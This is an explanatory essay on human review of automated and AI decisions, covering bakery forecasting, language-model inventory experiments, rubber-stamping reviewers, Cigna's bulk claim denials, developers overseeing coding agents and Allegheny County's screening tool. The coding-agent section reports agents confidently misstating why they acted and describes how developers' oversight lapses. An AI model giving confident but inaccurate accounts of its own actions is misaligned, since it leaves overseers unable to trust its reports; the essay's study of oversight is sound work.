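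Revilla and colleagues call the 13-week figures errors, but their description also fits a ratio of forecast to actual demand. In that case, 1.00 would be a perfect forecast and 0.78 would be 22% too low. On either reading, joint forecasting performs best for established products and worst for new ones.

The researchers argue that random fluctuations easily mislead people when a product has little history, whereas over a longer period people can use their knowledge of its life cycle. This conflicts with the car-parts experiments, where merchants did best with growth-stage products and added little accuracy on established ones. However, a car part can be in its growth stage for years, and the merchants heard from manufacturers how it was selling elsewhere, while a shampoo launched three months ago may have no such record anywhere. The software in China also received the retailer's demand signals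 and promotion schedule, which only the planners would have had at many other companies. Short sales histories seem to favour human review only when the reviewer has another source of information.

Random assignment makes the experiment better evidence about cause than the planners' records, but the analysis uses only the last of the 50 weeks. That week fell in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand was unusual and past sales were a poor guide to it. New products made up 27% of the sample, so if they were spread evenly, the result for joint forecasting of new products comes from about 70 SKUs. The experiment should carry less weight than its size suggests until someone repeats it in a more ordinary period.

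### When the forecast limits the sales

*Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) covers the longest record, more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months at a bakery business that introduced an AI system during that time. Staff quickly came to rely on the system and forecast errors fell, but errors were larger when staff overrode it.

This doesn't settle the matter in the software's favour, because sales fell too. The system was meant to reduce errors and overproduction, and its forecasts drifted downwards over the years. Fahse and Schmitt conclude that the smallest forecast error doesn't necessarily give the best business result.

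The decline resembles the earlier fish example, in which a shop that treats its sales as demand orders a little less each time. The same process at the bakery would explain how forecasts could become more accurate while the business sold less. The bakery data don't prove that this happened, because customers may have been buying less bread for other reasons.

Comparing forecasts with recorded sales can make overrides look worse than they were. Suppose the software forecasts 80 loaves and customers want 90. If the baker follows the software, the shop bakes 80 and sells 80, and the forecast appears perfect. If the baker raises it to 100, the shop sells 90. Both forecasts then appear wrong by 10, although the baker's decision sold ten more loaves. The comparison will therefore favour low forecasts unless it corrects for days when the shop sold out. Forecast value added has the same weakness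 wherever the forecast determines how much there is to sell.

Bakers may also have aims that an error measure leaves out. *When We Know More than AI Can Tell* (Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold, 2025) combined almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain with interviews, and found that bakers overruled the software deliberately. Some used information the system didn't have, from their senses and the situation in front of them. Others acted on motives that mattered to their craft but made little economic sense. Overriding the software for such motives may well increase the forecast error, and the baker may know that it will.

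Records like these show how often people change forecasts, in which direction, and whether the new number was closer to recorded sales, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if a company stopped the changes. Planners choose which forecasts to adjust, so the forecasts they change differ from the ones they leave alone. A larger error after an override could mean that the baker judged poorly, or that the baker stepped in on difficult days, such as public holidays, when any forecast would have been less accurate. Comparing both forecasts for the same day removes that problem, but recorded sales can still understate demand when bread sells out. The bakery could get a clearer answer by letting the software decide in some randomly chosen shops and the bakers in others, and comparing profits, as Kesavan and colleagues did with car parts.

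## People reviewing inventory orders proposed by a language model

In a game, researchers can replay the same weeks with software in charge, then a person, then both, whereas a trial in bakeries has to compare different shops. Baek and colleagues did this with an inventory game in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could revise a conventional formula's proposed order. Profits were highest when a person saw both the formula's and the model's proposals and made the decision.

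### The game and the ordering formula

The player manages one product. Each period, they see the stock on hand, the orders on the way, past demand, the date and a description of the product. They place an order, then deliveries arrive and customers buy from the available stock. Unsold units carry over at a holding cost, and sales missed during a stockout cannot be made up later.

The formula sets a target for everything the shop has in stock or on order, then orders the difference:

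target = (1 + *L*) × *m* + *z* × √(1 + *L*) × *s*

order = target − stock on hand − stock on the way

Here *m* is average past demand per period, *s* is its standard deviation and *L* is the promised delivery time in periods. The safety factor *z* comes from the critical ratio and is 0.84 for a ratio of 0.8. Suppose average demand is 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and delivery takes one period. The target is 200 + 24, or 224 units, so a shop with 30 units on hand and 90 on the way orders 104. The formula also caps each order, here at 133 units, so that a burst of sales doesn't trigger a huge order.

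The formula gives every past period the same weight, so it adapts slowly when demand changes. It can't use the fact that the product is a swimsuit and summer is coming. It also assumes that every order will arrive.

The language model receives the formula's order, an explanation of these weaknesses and an instruction to depart from the formula when one applies. It returns an order quantity with written reasons.

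### What the model adds to the formula

Baek and colleagues first tested the software without people on InventoryBench, their set of 1,320 test cases, 600 of them based on sales at the clothing retailer H&M. The score is profit as a share of what the shop would make if it met all demand and never held leftover stock. The formula alone scored 0.445, Google's Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494, and Gemini revising the formula's orders scored 0.538.

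The model helped most when delivery times were random and a quarter of orders never arrived. In those cases, the formula scored 0.154 and the revised orders scored 0.385. In one case, the formula counted 936 units as on the way and ordered nothing. The model identified several overdue shipments as lost, reduced the count to 390 and ordered 210 units.

When demand was steady and deliveries were reliable, the revisions lowered the score from 0.802 to 0.771. One such product had an average demand of about 100 units, with a chance peak of 145. The model treated the peak as a new level and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period, but demand was 115 and then 89. A reviewer would therefore have to accept some of the model's departures from the formula and reject others.

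The model's orders also depended too little on costs. A shop should have stock left in about half of all periods when a missed sale costs the same as a leftover unit, and in nearly all periods when a missed sale costs 19 times as much. Without the formula, Gemini had stock left 74% of the time in the first case and 76% in the second. The formula's figures were 47% and 60%. Delivery delays kept both methods from matching these targets exactly, but the model clearly overstocked products with thin margins.

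Other studies differ on how far language models share people's ordering biases. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. The models ordered too little of high-margin products and too much of low-margin ones, as people do, and reacted even more strongly than people to the latest demand. Giving them the formula for the optimal order didn't remove these biases. But GPT-4o came close to the optimal quantities, and *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that models' orders clustered near the optimum while people's varied widely. A reviewer who has learned one model's ordering patterns may therefore have to learn new ones when the model changes.

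### Three roles for 69 participants

In the classroom experiment, 69 participants managed inventory for swimwear, a blazer and trousers, with demand taken from real sales data. Each participant was meant to take a different role for each product, assigned at random, though some ran out of time. In the first role, the participant saw the formula's recommended order and decided how much to order. In the second, they also saw the model's proposed order and the explanation for it. In the third, the model placed the orders, and the participant could give it written advice every four periods.

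| Who decided the order | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's order | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing both orders | 0.534 |
| Model, with a person's periodic guidance | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision did better than the software alone, whether they were reviewing the formula's proposals or the model's, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. For people who already had the formula, the model's proposals raised scores by 0.068, after adjusting for differences between participants and products.

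### Final authority and periodic guidance

Two of the roles combined a person with the same formula and the same model. In the role that scored 0.534, the person approved or changed every order, which is human-in-the-loop review. The role that scored 0.464 was closer to supervision, and it scored slightly lower than the model did without guidance. That small difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the person's guidance helped.

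One reason may be timing, since a participant who spotted a problem just after one pause had to wait for the next while the model kept ordering. Another possible reason is that the model has to turn advice into a quantity. One participant told it to be "very aggressive" because few orders were arriving, an instruction that could mean ordering 20 extra units or 200. A participant with the final say would have entered the number directly.

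The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered more. Participants who could send advice every period might have done much better, even without the final say. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model or more frequent and structured guidance could narrow or reverse the gap. The result is therefore evidence against occasional written advice, but not against all forms of supervision.

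### What people corrected

The clearest corrections involved the trousers. Each order had a one in four chance of never arriving, but the formula kept counting lost orders as stock on the way. In the worked example, one lost order of 100 units would lower the shop's real target to 124, while demand over two periods was about 200. A second would lower it to 24. The false stock records described earlier have the same effect.

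The model sometimes missed the lost orders and followed the formula. In the later periods, participants who had the final say ordered much more than it proposed. Some of those who could only give advice also noticed the problem, and one told the model to ignore the stock in transit. But a simple program could also write off any order two periods overdue, and a company with such a program would gain less from this kind of review.

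In summer, participants ordered fewer blazers than the model proposed, and as autumn approached they ordered more. Across products, they also tended to depart from its proposals just after demand jumped. Baek and colleagues interpret this as people noticing shifts that the model had missed. It could also be the overreaction to recent demand that Liu and colleagues describe, because the average size of the adjustments doesn't show which ones raised profit.

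Unlike the car-parts merchants who talked to suppliers, these participants had little or no private information and saw essentially the same stock figures, dates and product descriptions as the model. Baek and colleagues argue that people and the model reason in similar ways but make partly different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. That benefit may not last, because a better model would make fewer mistakes for people to catch, whereas it would still lack what merchants learn from suppliers.

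### How many participants gained

A group's average can rise even if nobody does better than both the model and their own unaided play. Suppose weak players copy the model and strong players ignore it. The average will then beat both the model and the average person, although no individual has gained from combining the two. Baek and colleagues therefore define individual complementarity as

a person's score with the model − the higher of that person's score without it and the model's score alone.

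In this experiment, "without it" means with the formula only. No participant played the same product both with and without the model, so the researchers couldn't calculate any one person's gain. They could still calculate a minimum for the share of people who gained. Suppose 70 out of 100 people would score 0.5 or less if each took the better of their own result and the model's. If only 30 score 0.5 or less when they work with the model, at least 40 must have gained. The researchers use whichever cutoff score gives the largest difference between the two counts.

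| Product | Average individual gain (95% interval) | Minimum share who gained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% (36.0% to 80.5%) |
| Blazer | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% (12.0% to 58.0%) |
| Trousers | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% (15.6% to 66.0%) |

The average gain was clearly positive only for swimwear. The model did well on the blazer by itself, which made its orders harder to improve on. The average gain for the blazer was slightly negative, so if 30% of participants gained on it, others must have lost.

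The minimum shares are uncertain for two reasons. First, only about 21 people played each product in each role, and chance alone could make the largest difference between two groups of that size average as much as 17 percentage points. Second, the model's solo score is an average of 100 runs, so a participant who copied every proposal would beat it about half the time by luck. The swimwear figure is high enough to hold up despite both problems, but the other two may not be.

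### Why most human-AI teams do worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers used AI agents to collect experiments involving generative AI, and found a shortfall of 0.35. The shortfall persists with newer AI, so the classroom result is unusual.

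The relative skill of the person and the AI probably explains much of the difference. In the 2024 analysis, teams beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In one study, an AI was 73% accurate both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. With its help, people's accuracy rose from 81% to 90% on the birds and from 55% to 69% on the reviews, where they would have done better to accept every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at knowing when to trust themselves. In the inventory game, the person and the model performed almost equally well, scoring 0.466 and 0.482.

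The type of decision may also matter, because most experiments in the 2024 analysis asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, whereas an order can be any quantity. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the typical error by about 30%. The gain would be smaller here because people and the model made some of the same mistakes, but a participant who couldn't tell which figure was better could still benefit from choosing a quantity between the two.

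Participants could also check some of the model's reasons against the record, such as whether a delivery was four weeks late. This fits Fok and Weld's finding that a person and a model together did better than either alone when an explanation let the person verify the answer.

Chance may also have played a part. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled varied widely, and some teams did better than either member alone. One classroom experiment with three products is not enough to show that teams generally have this advantage in inventory decisions.

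### From the classroom to a shop

Participants were volunteers whose grades didn't depend on the results, and they managed one product at a time with charts of its history. A store employee with thousands of orders to confirm wouldn't have time to read the model's reasons for each one.

The game also showed demand during stockouts, which a shop's sales records do not. When that demand is hidden, a person and a model could both mistake sales for demand, and neither would catch the other's error.

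### Newer models

InventoryBench's original tests used Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, small models that newer ones have since surpassed. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five newer models run 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The simulation hid unmet demand. A conventional rule-based program finished with about 211,000 yuan. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three runs, while the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. The models also chose products and set prices, so the results don't measure ordering alone.

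No human reviewer took part. The meta-analysis suggests that a person who is much worse than GPT-6.1 Sol at this task would probably lower the model's profits by having the final say, but might help one of the weaker models.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) found that language models can recognize a problem and still order badly. Four models managed stock for a simulated importer during disruptions such as port congestion and supplier failures. The models identified 84% to 88% of the disruptions, usually within a week, but two of them did worse overall than a simple rule that didn't use any of the warning signs.

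In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed congestion at a port. After two weeks without stock, it still ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit, even though the same congestion was holding them up. Participants corrected a similar mistake for the trousers. A reviewer who read only the diagnosis would find it accurate and might approve the order, so the quantity needs a separate check.

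Models can also make the opposite mistake. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites evidence that they often fail to count all the goods already on order, which leads them to order too much. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), models tended to order nothing for a while and then a lot at once, although the game's costs gave them no reason to do so. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) found that orders varied between repeated runs even when customers bought the same amount every week. This variation makes it harder for a reviewer to learn from experience which proposals need correcting.

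A company can avoid some of this by having the model write an ordering program once, as researchers did in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026). A person could then test the program on past demand before using it, instead of judging a new proposal for every product each week.

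## Reviewers who approve without checking: experiments, insurance claims and software agents

A shop employee with thousands of orders to confirm may approve them without reading them, for lack of time. Reviewers with fewer outputs and more time can also get into the habit of approving without checking.

### Why reviewers stop checking

**Errors may be too rare to keep a reviewer in practice.** Suppose software makes one error in every 1,000 outputs and a reviewer handles 200 outputs a day. The reviewer will see an average of one error per five-day week, and none in more than a third of weeks. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time.

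Careful reviewers get little encouragement. Suppose they spot every error but also doubt 1% of the good outputs. In a typical week they will look into 11 outputs and find that ten were fine. They also get almost no feedback on what they approve. If they miss an error, a customer may complain to another department a month later, or not at all. When reviewers find no errors in a week, they therefore can't tell whether the software made none or they missed one.

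**Reviewers may have too little time.** A reviewer who receives 200 outputs in an eight-hour day without breaks has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can check 96 and must approve the other 104 unread, or give every output less than half the time it needs. Managers make this worse if they count completed approvals, as they did with the Robodebt notices, because a reviewer who takes time to check will have a worse record than a colleague who doesn't.

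**An independent check takes effort.** A reviewer can approve an output with one click, but to check it they may have to open a file, find the original figures and work out their own answer. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this as a choice between following the software without effort and making an effort that guarantees the right answer. In the model, the reviewer checks only if the chance that the software is wrong, multiplied by what a right answer is worth to them, outweighs the effort.

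Suppose a check costs a tenth of that value. If the software is right 80% of the time, the reviewer checks every output and every decision is right. If the software improves to 95%, checking no longer pays, so the reviewer follows every output and 5% of the decisions are wrong. Better software has led to worse decisions. (In the full model, the software is surer of some cases than others, and the reviewer checks only the doubtful ones.)

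This result depends on the assumption that a check always finds the right answer. If reviewers who decide for themselves are right only 72% of the time, they would do better to follow the software in both cases.

The model also leaves out who is harmed by a mistake. The reviewer has to do the work of checking, while most of the harm from an error usually falls on the company or a customer. Skipping the check can therefore make sense for the reviewer even when it is bad for everyone else.

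**The reviewer may take the blame for disagreeing.** An employee who approves a wrong payment can say that the system recommended it, but one who blocks a payment has to explain why and takes the blame alone if it was correct. Suppose an employee thinks a payment has a 30% chance of being wrong. Making a wrong payment would cost the company $50,000, and delaying a correct one would cost $1,000. The expected cost is $15,000 if the employee approves the payment and $700 if they block it, so the company would want them to block it. But there is a 70% chance that blocking it would only cause a delay, which the employee would have to answer for.

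This cause has less direct evidence than the others, and the risk doesn't stop every reviewer from disagreeing. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of child welfare screeners who were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

### Adjusting predictions of test scores

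Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people want the final say over an algorithm and how they use it. In their online experiment, 292 people, about half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school students ranked in a national mathematics test. The predictions were based on 20 profiles, each giving nine details about a student, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction.

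Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and had selected human predictions that were all within two percentiles of the model's. For 108 participants, the prediction they received became their answer. The other 184 saw the prediction already filled in as their answer and could submit it or change it by any amount.

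Participants who couldn't adjust the predictions chose the model 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust them raised this by 7 percentage points, in line with Dietvorst and colleagues' findings, and made participants more confident in their answers.

The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles for participants who couldn't change the predictions and 18.0 for those who could. The second group changed 63% of the predictions, typically by about 11 percentiles, so they hadn't simply clicked through.

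Participants intervened less often, and made smaller changes, when a prediction was far off. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of the predictions, which were at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they did intervene, they moved the large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. A change of 9.6 percentiles, even in the right direction, would leave an error of more than 16.

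This doesn't show that the participants were careless. They had the same nine details as the model. If a student had done far better than those details suggested, even a diligent reviewer couldn't have known that the prediction was badly wrong. Many of the missed errors would not count as overreliance by Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard. Participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn which of their changes helped.

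The experiment is therefore better evidence about reviewers who have no private information than about reviewers who don't bother to check. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake", but reviewers can't step in to stop large errors without some sign that an error is large. An admissions officer with a student's essays and references would have more information to judge by.

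Participants nevertheless wanted people to stay involved when an algorithm makes important decisions. Asked how often a person should remain in the loop, they gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

To test whether better advice reduces effort, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. They charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications, one at a time, and decided whether to interview each applicant for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so Dell'Acqua could compare each decision with the applicant's score.

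Dell'Acqua randomly divided the recruiters into four groups. One group worked alone, and the others received recommendations from an AI that they knew was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. They judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with the AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results below cover the remaining 32 applications, which came without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The result for each group with AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated difference for that group.

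| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, and they followed its advice more often. This is the main evidence that better advice makes reviewers less careful. But recruiters with no AI took about as long as those with the 85% AI, so the difference is better described as the weaker AI slowing recruiters down than as the better one making them hurry. The study's other measure of effort, how often recruiters clicked to see more of an application, didn't differ clearly between the groups.

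The effect on the decisions is less certain. Recruiters with the 75% AI made a slightly larger share of correct decisions than those with the 85% AI, but the difference could easily be chance. Their lead was larger on the accuracy score, which also takes into account how confident recruiters were in each decision, but that lead was of borderline statistical significance. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of it. Those who had used AI advice before spent an extra 16 seconds on each application when they had the 75% AI.

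Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, compares the recruiters' accuracy with the AI's. Recruiters using the 85% accurate AI made only 74% of decisions correctly. They rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations. To finish 11 points below the AI, they must have corrected about 8 of its mistakes and reversed about 18 of its correct recommendations, so their main problem was that they overrode it too often. Recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong still overruled it 15% of the time.

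These counts are rough. The same calculation for the 75% AI implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its mistakes, which is hard to believe given that they were right 72% of the time on their own.

Collins also points out that the instructions differed in more than the percentages. Recruiters read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some". The wording could have influenced them as much as the figures did. Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy wouldn't replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

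The experiment gives little support for Dell'Acqua's suggestion that a company may need a lower-quality AI to get the best results from its staff. A company that replaced the 85% AI with the 75% one would have paid for 11 more seconds per application and got about the same number of correct decisions. It would have got more correct decisions by accepting every recommendation from the 85% AI.

### Cigna's bulk denials

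The recruiters could open every section of an application before deciding. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed denials of insurance claims without seeing the patient's records, according to a 2023 investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

American insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a company doctor to review the claim first. Usually a nurse screens the claim and then a doctor examines it. Former Cigna executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than reviewing it.

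More than a decade before the investigation, Cigna introduced a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software checks each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover it. If there is no match, the claim goes to a doctor to deny.

Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches. One recalled that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

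Several of the causes of rubber-stamping were present at Cigna. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases. A doctor could sign with a click, whereas a real check would have required records that the system didn't display. Feedback was also scarce, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. If 10% of the 300,000 denials had been wrong and 5% of those patients had appealed, 30,000 people would have received a wrong bill and Cigna would have heard from 1,500 of them. A count of appeals can therefore understate wrong denials, just as sales figures understate demand after a stockout.

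Appeals could also be slow. One patient, himself a doctor, asked Cigna to reconsider its refusal to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

The process was designed to work without the doctors reading the files. They hadn't gradually stopped reading them, so automation bias doesn't explain much of this. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX cases and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle". He said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that everyone gains when insurers don't pay for unnecessary care. Another former official said Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

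#### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care, although patients could still be left with the bill.

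A Cigna presentation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system was meant to speed up payment. In 2014 the company was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is around $135 per denial, less than the reported cost of an ordinary review, so the denials would save money only if nobody examined the claims individually.

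These figures don't show how many denials were wrong. A rule that matches tests to diagnoses may be right most of the time, and it is unclear how many claims the system approved. But 1.2 seconds is too short to open and read a patient's file. If the documents are accurate, the doctors signed for examinations they hadn't done, whether or not the denials were correct. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law, which requires them to evaluate each case objectively and flexibly.

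#### The lawsuits and state law

Cigna members sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they accused it of breaking state rules that require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits to the six named plaintiffs, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs say they are challenging the denial of thousands of insurance claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

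A decision is still a long way off. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In it, both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to argue that the case should cover a whole class of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Another class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

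After the California ruling, the insurance broker NFP noted that several state legislatures were also considering bills on health insurers' use of AI. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, taking into account the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A regulator enforcing such a rule would need to know which records the reviewer had opened, because a reviewer can sign a decision without opening any.

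### Software agents that ask permission

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can carry out a task by itself. A coding agent, for example, can edit files and run commands. Developers can set these agents to ask permission before certain actions, such as deleting a file. The developer then acts as a human-in-the-loop reviewer.

If an agent asks a developer for approval 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the developer will see about one harmful request every two working weeks. The other 999 will interrupt their work needlessly. A request may also lack the information needed to judge it. Deleting a folder is harmless if it holds temporary files but disastrous if it holds the only copy of the customer records, so the developer has to stop and check what is in it.

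*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* suggests that many developers don't follow an agent's work closely enough to know the answer already. In July and August 2025, three researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at the same company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was running, and most never looked closely at its reasoning. They noticed trouble mainly through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. When an agent went off course, some found that new instructions didn't help and they had to start again.

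An agent's explanation of its own actions isn't a reliable substitute for watching it. One developer estimated that 10% of the time the agent was wrong about why it had done something, and said it sounded very confident even when it was wrong.

The developers put more effort into what happened before and after the run. Some wrote lists of things the agent must never delete. Many agreed on a plan with it and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. Afterwards they reviewed the finished code, which was difficult because there was so much of it and they hadn't written it. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Each time an agent corrected a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

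They coped by taking shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others accepted code that passed its tests, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Some trusted the agent when they knew too little to judge its work. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This person had reviewed every line but could say only that the lines "looked legit".

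Some of these shortcuts are better than others. A test is useful evidence if a person has checked that it covers what the program should do. If the agent wrote both the code and the test, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and had more confidence in the result if they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the figure could be close to 10%.

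The developers also checked some work more carefully than the rest. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues needed to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. This is a sensible use of limited attention, like having merchants review only the car parts that earn the most.

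*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* doesn't measure how often developers approved an agent's work or how many errors they missed. Its interviews also can't show how common each shortcut is, since most of the 17 interviewees worked for one company and gave their agents fairly small tasks.

### What a high approval rate shows

Prison staff in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, then confirm or change its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites research in which staff agreed with the software 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions that a prisoner would reoffend were correct.

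Suppose the software assesses 1,000 prisoners and predicts that 100 will reoffend, but about 82 of those 100 will not. Staff change only 32 of the 1,000 assessments, so even if every change corrects a false prediction, at least 50 will remain. In this example, we can tell from the approval rate alone that staff left most of the false predictions in place.

It doesn't show that the staff were careless. Prisoners with an 18% chance of reoffending may be much more dangerous than average, and it may be impossible to predict which 18 in every 100 will reoffend. The staff might also have made the same assessments without the software.

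The approval rate for software agents depends heavily on what they ask about. An agent that asks permission to read files as well as to delete them will be approved more often than one that asks only to delete them, and most of those approvals will be justified. If the rate rises over several months, the agent may have improved or its users may have grown tired of reading the requests. The rate will also rise if a developer blocks dangerous commands in advance, because users will no longer see the requests they would have refused.

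If a reviewer approves something faster than anyone could have read it, the reviewer did not really check it. A developer can read a request to list the files in a folder in one second, but not a 500-line change. A slower approval is much weaker evidence that the reviewer checked well. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 50% longer on each application than those who worked alone, but got only three more decisions right in every hundred.

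## Child welfare screeners, judges and admissions readers

A high approval rate can't show whether reviewers would notice a faulty output, because usually nobody knows which outputs were faulty. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call screeners decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which rates each report's risk from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a software fault had made some of the scores wrong, which made it possible to check whether screeners had noticed.

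### The Allegheny fault

The tool uses county records to predict whether a child will end up in care outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that any child in the report received on either prediction. If a child's score for going into care is 18 or more, the report is labeled a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

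Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. They studied 11,802 reports, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the reports whose scores were too low, such as a 12 that should have been a 17, and about 30% of the others. If they had relied only on the score, they would have investigated both groups equally often. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the score for going into care was more than 12 points too low.

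Screeners were also less likely to investigate a report when the mandatory label had been applied by mistake. They investigated 66% of all reports with the label, but only 57% of those mislabeled this way.

The investigators' findings support these decisions. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose scores were underestimated later received services, compared with 15% of the others. This isn't a fully independent check, because investigators may have relied on some of the same family records as the screeners.

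Besides seeing the score, the screeners knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which still held the correct family history. They had also learned to do the job without the tool. The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, who intervened least often on the worst predictions, had only the details that the model had used.

Distrust may have helped too. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which Allegheny screeners had been told little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. But they didn't ignore it entirely. Among reports that merited the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the county introduced the tool to 71% afterwards, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

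#### Why the evidence is strong, and where it stops

The child welfare screeners' decisions are the strongest evidence that reviewers can catch errors without being warned about them. The screeners were trained staff handling real reports, and researchers could not ethically have planted such errors in an experiment. The recalculated scores also let researchers judge each error against a standard, which records of overrides usually lack.

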